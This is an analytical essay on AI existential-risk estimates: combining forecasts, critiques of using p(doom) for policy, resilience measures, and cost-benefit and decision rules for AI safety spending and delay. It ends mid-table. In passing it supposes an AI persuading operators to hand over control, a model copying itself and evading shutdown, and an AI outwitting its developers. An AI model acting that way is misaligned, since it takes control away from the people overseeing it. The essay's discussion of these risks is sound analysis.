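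titotal discusses an example from a forum post about asteroids. The post's author imagines that people develop the technology to deflect asteroids and that someone misuses it to steer one into the Earth. The author thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 in 10,000 this century. titotal answers that very few people want to kill everyone, that such a mission would need dozens or hundreds of them to cooperate, and that hitting a planet is harder than missing it. These are reasons to keep P(X | not A) very low even if some other argument for safety fails.

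A flawed argument can also overstate a risk. titotal took data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended the trend in deaths per attack to the whole human population, which gave a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction within 50 years. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the result would be a thousand times lower. Ord and colleagues grant that an error can make an estimate too high or too low, but an estimate of three in a billion can fall by at most three in a billion and can rise by far more.

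For AI, the important number is therefore the probability of catastrophe a skeptic would assign if her reasons for calm turned out to be wrong. She would then face the prospect of machines more capable than people, with no good argument that people could control them, and very few would call that a one-in-a-million risk. Concerned researchers don't depend on this reasoning, because the probabilities of disaster they claim "are very far from tiny", as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes.

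### Combining 20% and 0.12%

At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%. Someone who respects both groups and wants one number has at least three ways to combine them:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | (20% + 0.12%) / 2 | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | √(0.2 × 0.0012) | 1.5% |
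| Geometric mean of the odds | √(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173, converted back to a probability | 1.7% |

The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks that one of the two groups has the correct picture of AI and that each is equally likely to have it. The mean hardly depends on how low the lower estimate is. If the skeptics had said one in a million, it would still be 10%.

The geometric mean of the probabilities treats a tenfold difference as equally important anywhere on the scale. However, it can give inconsistent results. The two groups' probabilities of no catastrophe are 80% and 99.88%, whose geometric mean is 89.4%. Adding the 1.5% for catastrophe gives 90.9%, but the two should total 100% because one or the other must happen.

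Odds avoid this problem. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7% for catastrophe and 98.3% for no catastrophe. It suits similarly skilled forecasters who are about as likely to overestimate the odds by some factor as to underestimate them by the same factor. But a single extreme answer can change the result a lot. If the skeptics had said one in a million, the combined estimate would fall to 0.05%, and if anyone said exactly zero, it would be zero whatever the others said.

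The methods also handle new evidence differently. Suppose both groups learn of a test result that triples the odds of catastrophe, raising their estimates to 42.9% and 0.36%. The geometric mean of the odds also triples, so it doesn't matter whether we combine the estimates before or after the result. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. The new estimates average 21.6%, but tripling the odds of the old average gives 25.1%. For someone who initially gave the two groups equal weight, 25.1% is right, because the result was more likely if the concerned group was right and should therefore raise her confidence in that group from 50% to about 58%.

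For this pair, the arithmetic mean makes more sense. The two groups spent weeks sharing evidence and still disagreed about how the world works, so their estimates aren't two noisy readings of the same quantity, and 1.7% would match neither group's picture. But a reader can weight the groups unequally. Giving the concerned group an 8% chance of being right would also produce 1.7%, and giving it 25% would produce 5.1%. Stating the weight openly is better than leaving it to a formula, because other people can then argue about it.

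### Does the average mislead?

Bates wrote the essay for a contest in which a foundation, the Future Fund, invited people to change its estimates of AI risk. Bates argues that a single average hides how likely the risk is to be low. Multiplying the average survey answers for the six steps gives 18.7%. Bates then used a method that Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord had devised to study why we see no alien civilizations. A spreadsheet picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the six answers, and does this 5,000 times.

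About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were at or above 50%. Bates used their geometric mean, 1.6%, as the headline estimate. The results cluster at the low end because high answers can't compensate for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even adding a sixth step at 100% wouldn't raise the product.

Bates is right about the shape of the results, but it doesn't follow that the probability of catastrophe is 1.6%. Suppose an argument has two steps, and for each step half of the respondents say 10% and half say 90%. Drawing one answer at random for each step and multiplying the two gives equally likely products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, and their geometric mean is 9%. But someone who thinks the four are equally likely to be the true risk should expect catastrophe with a probability of (1% + 9% + 9% + 81%) / 4, or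 25%, which is also the product of the two steps' average answers, 50% × 50%.

One reader of the essay made this objection and reported that the arithmetic mean of Bates's simulated results was 9.65%, six times the headline figure. Since independent draws can't lower the arithmetic mean, the survey averages that produced 18.7% were probably not ordinary means. Bates answered that the choice of average mattered less than the whole distribution, and admitted only weakly preferring the geometric mean of odds.

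The method also mixes answers from different people, which assumes that a person's view on one step is unrelated to her view on the next. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. In the two-step example, suppose the same half of the respondents says 90% for both steps. The only possible products are then 1% and 81%, and their mean is 41% instead of 25%. Ignoring the correlation, which is the mistake Silver's critics accused him of, again makes the answer too low.

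### When the spread matters

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a safeguard that costs 5 units would prevent it completely. Anyone who goes by expected value should buy the safeguard if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. For a single decision that she has to make now, only the mean probability matters, so she should buy it whether she is sure that the risk is 10% or thinks it equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, which average about 10%.

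If she can find out which estimate is right before deciding, the spread between the estimates also matters. Someone who is sure of 10% would buy the safeguard anyway, so the information is worth nothing to her. Someone who thinks 20% and 0.12% are equally likely to be right would buy it only if the answer is 20%. Half the time she would pay 5 units, and half the time she would accept an expected loss of 0.12, for an average of 2.56. Without the information she would pay 5, so the information is worth 2.44 units to her, almost half the price of the safeguard.

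Bates draws much the same conclusion and thinks funders should spend far more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, since doing so could save trillions of dollars in unnecessary safeguards. In the survey, self-described experts gave a 76% chance that an AI able to do a lot of damage would go on to disempower humanity, compared with 57% among all respondents. That difference accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two groups' overall estimates, so Bates recommends studying whether people could contain such an AI.

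Waiting for an answer is risky because the catastrophe may come first. In the example, waiting is worthwhile if less than about a quarter of the total danger falls in the waiting period. If more does, she should buy the safeguard now, even though she may later learn she didn't need it.

The spread also matters when people take the same risk repeatedly. Suppose companies release ten generations of AI, each with the same chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance is known to be 10%, the probability of getting through all ten without a catastrophe is about 35%. If it is equally likely to be 20% every time or 0.12% every time, the probability is about 55%, because there is an even chance that the releases carry hardly any danger.

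Survival would also be evidence about which estimate is right. After five generations without a catastrophe, the probability that the risk is 20% would fall from 50% to about 25%, and the estimated risk for the next release would fall from 10% to 5%. This holds only if each generation is as dangerous as the one before. If danger grows with capability, five safe releases of weaker systems are much weaker evidence about the sixth.

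## Deciding whether such numbers should guide policy

Averaging 20% and 0.12% makes sense only if both numbers are useful. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that such numbers are not useful to governments. They oppose a state using forecasts of AI catastrophe to justify limiting what people may do, but they don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise, and they accept that a company might find the forecasts helpful.

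### The case against using the numbers

Car insurers can justify a probability to someone who doubts it by counting past accidents among similar drivers. Their choice of reference class, the set of past cases they count, might change the estimate by about 20%, which still leaves it accurate enough for their purposes. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things we don't know.

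A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI. Some assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, they can't infer from this whether people would stay in control of it.

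The remaining basis for these numbers is personal judgment, which we often trust because of a forecaster's record. But being good at predicting elections doesn't show that she can predict an alien landing, and ordinary scoring hardly penalizes her for exaggerating tiny risks. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

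Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about it are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score infinitely penalizes a forecaster for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster will report the top of her range. This last argument is weak because, as they concede in a footnote, the score rewards her for reporting the mean of her range, which is the number an expected-value calculation requires.

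The political part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger. People have to obey a law, whereas anyone can quote odds on the Kentucky Derby without giving reasons because nobody has to take the bet. They hold that a state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". The need for an explanation grows when a policy is a heavy burden and when that burden falls much harder on some people than on others. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The owner of a small company that depends on such a model could fairly ask why she has to give it up, and "the median expert said 3%" gives her no reasoning to examine. The problem is worse when billions of lives are at risk, because even a 1% estimate that nobody can defend would then be a reason, based on expected value, to consider stopping AI development.

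They still want governments to act, through policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". In a Jotwell review of their later work, a legal scholar reads them as opposing only safety laws they see as too aggressive, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not laws about deepfakes or lost jobs.

They advised anyone who does use the numbers to prefer the superforecasters' estimates to the AI experts', because domain experts generally predict worse. But the tournament's resolved questions have since shown no such gap, and the experts did better on the AI questions.

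### Stated guesses and unstated ones

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that everyone who talks about AI policy is making predictions, and that numbers make predictions easier to check and argue with. She imagines a skeptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million. The skeptic thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the existential risk estimate to one in a thousand if that happened.

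Those numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of an attack times a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's total. Hickman probably didn't notice the slip, but it supports her point. If the skeptic had said only that the risk was remote and that a big cyberattack would be worrying, nobody could have found the contradiction.

Vague predictions are also hard to prove wrong. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes one from June 2024 with the subtitle "Scaling will run out. The question is when." Because that prediction has no date, no amount of further progress from bigger models could refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor use a number themselves when they want to be clear. They remarked that Lina Khan's 15% was about a thousand times too high for someone who calls herself an optimist, which puts their cutoff for optimism near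 0.015%.

Hickman's best example is the war in Ukraine. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% within days of the question opening, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. On February 9, Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on February 24.

But those forecasters had news to react to every week and learned within three months whether they were right. A forecast of extinction by 2100 can be checked only against things that would happen along the way, such as an AI system passing some test. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting those, and Hickman thinks identifying the precursors of a catastrophe matters more than the details of people's p(doom)s, so they disagree less than it first appears. Hickman gives good reasons for writing the number down, but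 those reasons don't justify basing a law on it.

Katja Grace points out in the AI Impacts FAQ that governments already act on guesses. A government that ignores the estimates and leaves AI companies alone is still acting as if the risk were small enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree and still say that a guess is not enough to justify taking away someone's freedom. Grace doesn't claim that it is, and thinks the right response to her survey is often urgent and more dedicated analysis rather than acting on the exact numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended something similar a year later in *AI as Normal Technology*, which made reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy.

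An article in Lawfare makes the related point that policymakers shouldn't ignore experts' estimates merely because they are imprecise. It says that a majority of AI experts give an estimate of 10% or higher. That was true for only one of the three question wordings in Grace's 2023 survey, though the argument would work nearly as well with 5%. Still, a government that had quoted the 10% figure to defend a law would have had to explain the discrepancy.

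### Does ignorance count against both sides?

Narayanan and Kapoor ended their 2024 essay by calling restrictions on AI development unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). In a comment, a reader asked how anyone could be confident that a policy would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it.

We can know the direction of a policy's effect on a risk without knowing the size of the risk. Removing a hotel's sprinklers makes a deadly fire more likely, even if we don't know how often hotels burn. But we need evidence about the direction. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that keeping powerful models out of most people's hands is a single line of defense, which one breakthrough in cheap training could break, leaving a society that had relied on it badly prepared.

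That argument is plausible, but it concerns a situation without precedent. It is no better supported by a reference class, an accepted theory or a track record than the extinction forecasts are. By the standard of the 2024 essay, it shows that restrictions might increase the risk, not that they are likely to. The word "unnecessary" is even harder to defend, because whether a precaution is necessary depends on how large the risk is.

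In a footnote, they answer that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates, and that their opponents don't carry the same burden. This is a reasonable rule about who has to persuade whom, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. It also leaves out the people who bear the risk. A company that trains a dangerous system exposes billions of people to a danger they never agreed to, and a government that allows this is relying on a belief that the danger is small, which reasonable people can also reject. Both sides can therefore appeal to a presumption in favor of liberty, so it doesn't settle whether to restrict AI development.

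Restricting AI also has uncertain effects. A government that tries to eliminate the worst case may impose high costs, lose large benefits or create new risks that nobody can estimate. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* makes this point about regulation in general.

Some people conclude from "nobody knows" that "it will be fine", a mistake that Alexander (2023) named in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that nobody can foresee those of AI either, and that "we should take the plunge". Alexander argues that if astronomers spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, nobody would be reassured by having no idea what would happen.

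Past cases would not settle the question either. Alexander notes that one could count about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and conclude that the risk from a new one is about 0%. One could also count about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, and conclude that the risk is about 100%. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor as much as it undermines Cowen, since it shows how little one can prove from a reference class here. The record of inventions is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if every major invention carried a 1% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving a hundred of them would still be 37%.

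Alexander is wrong that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. If we knew nothing about whether AI will kill everyone, make everyone rich, or do neither, giving each outcome 50% would add up to 150%. Ignorance alone doesn't support 50% any more than it supports zero, and Alexander's own figure of 33% must rest on arguments about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid the fallacy. They never say that AI is safe because nobody can predict it, and they come close only when they call restrictions unnecessary. By 2025 they had given positive reasons for expecting AI to stay under control, including that new technologies spread slowly, which leaves people time to adapt. That expectation is itself a forecast, and *AI is not normal technology* makes the fair criticism that it too relies on a reference class, in this case earlier technologies.

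*AI as Normal Technology* presents its picture of the future as a "median outcome". That tells us little about catastrophe, because someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone also expects humanity to survive in the median outcome. A reader could accept the paper's whole picture of the typical future and still agree with Hubinger.

### Imprecise, uninformative, or too weak to justify coercion

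People who quote the 2024 essay often conflate three claims that need separate answers. The first is that the numbers are imprecise, which nobody in this debate seriously denies, not even the people who give them.

The second claim, that the numbers carry no information, goes too far. The AI experts' forecasts of AI progress were better, which is some reason to trust their view of how fast AI will improve. Their conditional forecasts are also useful to a government because they link the danger to the speed of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor are closest to being right about the last steps to extinction, such as what a superintelligent system would do if it escaped control. Even people who had spent weeks on the arguments still disagreed widely about those steps, and nobody's forecasting record shows whether 1% or 5% is the better estimate.

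The third claim, that the numbers shouldn't justify coercion, holds in a narrower form. A percentage alone is a poor reason to close someone's business, but a government can have better reasons, such as a test in which a leading model copied itself and evaded shutdown. Citizens could examine and dispute that evidence, and it would have value even without an exact probability. The same standard applies to low estimates, so the superforecasters' 0.38% can't justify telling people not to worry any more than 3% can justify a ban.

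In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available, but points out that policymakers can ask experts questions that don't require probabilities as answers.

### Policies that need no estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor's own answer is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their 2026 essay draws on the history of computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies paid people to report flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Restricting access to computers was not the main response. Programs that find flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

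They propose using AI to search for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids as well as in technology companies. To guard against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and track dangerous materials. These measures would help even if the next attacker used no AI, so a government doesn't need a p(doom) to see that they are worthwhile.

People who take catastrophe more seriously can support resilience policies too. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that widely available AI could help someone kill thousands or millions of people. But she thinks strict controls on who gets the models would be ineffective and would damage freedom, and she prefers an approach centered on resilience.

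A government that invests in resilience still has to decide whether to restrict AI development as well. Suppose again that a catastrophe would cost 100 units. A resilience program costs 1 unit, saves 1.5 units by preventing ordinary hacking and disease, and cuts the probability of catastrophe by a tenth, so it is worth having whatever that probability is. A restriction on AI development would cost another 5 units and halve the remaining probability. If the original probability is 0.1%, the restriction prevents only 0.045 units of expected harm, but if it is 20%, the restriction prevents 9. The restriction is worth its cost if the original probability is above about 11%. So the government can start the program without estimating the probability, but to decide on the restriction it needs at least a rough view of whether the probability is above 11%.

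The reader who raised the symmetry objection made a similar point. Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also be good enough if the risk is high.

Resilience also works best against harms that people survive and learn from. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* compares it to the layers of protection that made electricity safe enough for a child to switch on a light. Engineers could add those layers after fires and electrocutions because each accident left nearly everyone alive. An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so resilience can help only by stopping the events that lead to it. Better DNA screening might stop an engineered virus, but it is much less clear what would stop an AI system that had outwitted its developers.

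Kapoor and Narayanan leave room for stronger measures. In the 2026 essay they call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They are fairly comfortable with voluntary testing before a model's release, which could give defenders time to prepare. But it is hard to see how anyone could judge whether an intervention's justification is strong enough without some idea of how likely the harm is.

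They also ask why governments have done so little about resilience if it is such a good idea. They answer that resilience needs money from legislators and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Private money has begun to arrive. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience, and that British searches for "AI resilience" rose 4,500% in a year.

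### The position in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have become less relaxed about preparation. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summed up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." By November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and said that it "must become central". Its three authors expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, though they expect the pace of that transformation to depend mostly on how fast people and organizations can change.

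The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes a 2025 passage in which Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation's role in AI research to grow gradually, with no "singular, discontinuous moment" of recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project, which expects such a loop to begin within two to ten years, replied that its own forecast has no sudden jump either. It argued that continuous change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

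Kapoor and colleagues now say they take recursive self-improvement seriously, and they have founded a nonprofit, STABL, to measure progress toward it. They think most existing tests are misleading because those tests use tasks where success is easy to verify, so they plan to give AI agents long, open-ended research projects. In their first results, from two case studies published in August, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. The team intends to repeat the tests as models improve.

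How well AI agents do open-ended research is a possible crux for Narayanan and Kapoor that doesn't involve p(doom). In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they believed this, they would agree that managing the transition to AGI safely should be a global priority. But they didn't think the forecast was about parity in any sense that mattered, because the question defined it by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. Open-ended research is a far better test by their own standards. They could say now how well agents would have to do at it, and by what date, before they would support restrictions they currently oppose.

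## Choosing an action when the probability is uncertain

Someone who can't decide whether the risk from AI is 0.12% or 20% may still be able to decide what to do. For any measure there is a break-even probability, above which it is worth its cost. Suppose that a measure costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone. If each of the 8 billion people alive counts for $1 million, the stakes are $8,000 trillion, and at a risk of p the measure is worth p × 0.1 × $8,000 trillion. That equals the cost when

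p = 1 / (0.1 × 8,000) = 0.125%.

These values are illustrative and keep the arithmetic simple. At 20%, the concerned group's final median in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the measure is worth $160 trillion. At the skeptics' 0.12%, it is worth $0.96 trillion, just short of the threshold. The comparison is rough because both groups estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, which some people could survive.

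Changing one input at a time shows when the disagreement matters:

| Change | Break-even | Worth it at 0.12%? | Worth it at 20%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.125% | No, barely | Yes |
| Each life counts for $10 million | 0.0125% | Yes | Yes |
| The measure removes half of the risk | 0.025% | Yes | Yes |
| It removes 1% of the risk | 1.25% | No | Yes |
| It costs $10 trillion | 1.25% | No | Yes |
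| Only 330 million Americans count | 3% | No | Yes |
| It costs $200 trillion | 25% | No | No |
| It removes 0.01% of the risk | 125% | No | No |

The two sides need to settle their dispute about the probability only when the break-even probability lies between their estimates. Otherwise they should make the same choice. The effectiveness of the measure matters as much as the probability, because the formula multiplies them. A concerned researcher who puts the probability at 20% but expects the measure to remove only one part in 2,000 of the risk should oppose it, while a skeptic who puts the probability at 0.12% but expects the measure to remove half the risk should support it. Someone who thinks the measure would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe of restrictions on AI, should oppose it at any probability.

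How to value what is at stake is also open to dispute. Counting trillions of possible future people would make the break-even probability so low that almost any imaginable danger would exceed it, and many people take this as a reason to distrust the method.

### What governments should pay

Governments already weigh costs against small risks of death in road safety and pollution policy. American agencies estimate how much people will pay to avoid a small risk of death and use that to calculate the value of a statistical life, which the Department of Transportation put at $11.8 million in 2021. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. The measures they list against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over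 ten years, and they expect these measures to lower the risk of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

Since the catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe, which the two authors think more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

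The argument's weak point is its assumption that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley don't derive this figure, and only say it is plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. The assumption is modest, though, because they put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, and the measures need to remove only about a twentieth of that. Even if someone sees no danger from AI, nuclear war and pandemics still pose a risk of about 0.8%, and the measures would need to remove an eighth of it. But AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the budget, so the result is little guide to how much to spend on them.

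In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per head.

How much to spend depends on how much it reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years. Unlimited spending could at most halve that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones gets this result without counting future generations.

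Nobody has measured how much each dollar of safety spending reduces the risk, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. In his main example, his approximate formula gives zero for any risk below about a third of one percent, so the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration could accept his model and still spend nothing. Someone who doesn't know which simulation is right has to choose one level of spending for all of them, and the best choice need not be the 8.1% average.

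### How much risk to accept for growth

Deciding whether to build AI at all is harder than deciding on safety spending. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year people use it, but also has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Judging by American estimates of the value of life, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI therefore costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the risk is worth taking. If the annual risk is 2%, the cost rises to 12% and people should switch the AI off at once.

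If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, how long to run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Jones would then run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as people get richer, so he would stop after four and a half years and accept only a 4% chance of extinction.

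Jones makes an exception for an AI that also cures diseases. Longer lives don't lose their value the way extra money does, so people could reasonably accept a larger risk to get them. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding economic growth that doesn't depend on AI. This weakens the case for taking high risks, because people who decline the risk still get richer.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world that grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover with one that grows by 30% a year if the AI in charge doesn't kill everyone at the start. With a coefficient of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 0.28%. With a coefficient of 1, it is 45%.

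The 0.28% depends on the level of consumption at which being alive has no value, which Growiec and Prettner need in order to compare life with death. One can reproduce their figures by assuming that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. But at a coefficient of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth over 400 times a year's consumption, while Jones puts it at six times. With Jones's value in their formula, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%, so it would be a mistake to quote 0.28% as the limit that economics sets.

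Their estimate of what safety is worth holds up better. At a coefficient of 1, they find that avoiding a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. With Jones's value of life, the figure would still be about 80%. This is less of a sacrifice than it sounds because they assume the economy grows by 30% a year. After eight years, the remaining 12.5% would be more than people consume today.

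Together, these papers make a good case for spending much more on safety if the risk is around 1%. They don't settle how much risk would justify stopping, because that threshold ranges from under 1% to almost 50% depending on assumptions about the value of money and of life.

### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, then during a one-year delay about 0.8% of the people now alive would die who could have been saved. To save lives on balance, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.12% could never justify the delay on this basis, while someone who puts it at 20% would need the delay to remove about 4% of that risk. If the superintelligence could prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the required reduction would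 be 0.08 percentage points.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life instead of deaths. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choices were to launch it now or never, launching would raise life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97%. This limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

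In practice people can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom gives a formula for the best time, which weighs the deaths during the wait against the fall in risk. Starting from a 20% risk, it gives these results:

- If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, launch at once, because waiting achieves too little.
- If it removes 10% a year, wait about eight months.
- If it removes half each year, wait about two and a half years.

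Giving future years less weight, with a 3% discount rate, lengthens the eight months to more than two and a half years.

These waits are short because Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would wait until the AI risk removed by another year of research no longer exceeded the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, would end humanity that year. If that chance is 0.1% a year, and AI risk starts at 20% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, she should wait about 29 years, whereas Bostrom's calculation gives eight months for the same p(doom). Even on her view, some risk can be worth taking. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

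Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another critic, in the online discussion of the paper, expected people to quote it in favor of acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not call his approach the correct one or endorse it all things considered, and that he was examining one part of a complicated ethical question. He suggests developing the technology quickly and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it, since researchers can learn most about safety when they can test the actual system.

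### Four rules for choosing

Bostrom and the economists all calculate expected values, which requires a probability. Other rules work with a range of probabilities or with none. The table below gives invented losses for three actions, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 100.

| Action | AI is harmless | AI is dangerous, but safety work is enough | AI is dangerous, and only a halt is enough |
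| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Invest in safety and monitoring | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Halt | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The loss from halting is 10 because people go without the benefits of advanced AI. We assume the two dangerous cases are equally likely, so a 20% probability of danger means 10% for each.

The expected-value rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. At a probability of 0.12%, that action is proceeding, with an expected loss of 0.12, compared with 1.06 for investing and 10 for halting. At 5%, it is investing, at 3.5, compared with 5 for proceeding and 10 for halting. At 20%, halting is narrowly best, at 10, compared with 11 for investing and 20 for proceeding. The best choice changes from proceeding to investing at 2%, and from investing to halting at 18%.

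**Maximin.** A person who follows this rule chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses are 100, 101 and 10, so she halts, even if the chance of danger is one in a billion. But suppose she adds a fourth case, in which another country builds a deadly AI whatever she does. The worst losses become 100, 101 and 110, and now she proceeds, however improbable the fourth case is, because everyone dies in the worst case anyway and halting only adds to the loss.

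**Minimax regret** favors the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. An action's regret is its loss minus the loss from the best action in the same case. If AI is harmless, halting has a regret of 10. If only a halt would have been enough, investing has a regret of 91. The largest possible regrets are 99 for proceeding, 91 for investing and 10 for halting, so this rule also favors a halt. Adding the country that builds a deadly AI regardless doesn't change the result, because the regrets in that case are only 0, 1 and 10.

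The two rules give different answers if halting does a lot of harm. Suppose halting causes a loss of 60 in all three original cases, perhaps because many people die of diseases that AI would have cured. Someone using maximin still halts, since a loss of 60 is better than a loss of 100. But the largest regret is now 60 for halting and only 41 for investing, so someone who wants to minimize their largest regret invests.

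**Maxmin expected utility** is a rule that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 for people who have a range of probabilities rather than a single number. Someone using it calculates each action's expected value for every probability in the range, then chooses the action whose lowest expected value is highest. For a range from 0.12% to 20%, the worst expected losses are 10 for a halt, 11 for investing and 20 for the remaining option, so the rule favors a halt. Someone who instead used the midpoint, 10.06%, would invest, because the expected losses would be 6.03 for investing, 10 for a halt and 10.06 for the remaining option.

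| Rule | 0.12% | 5% | 20% | Anywhere from 0.12% to 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
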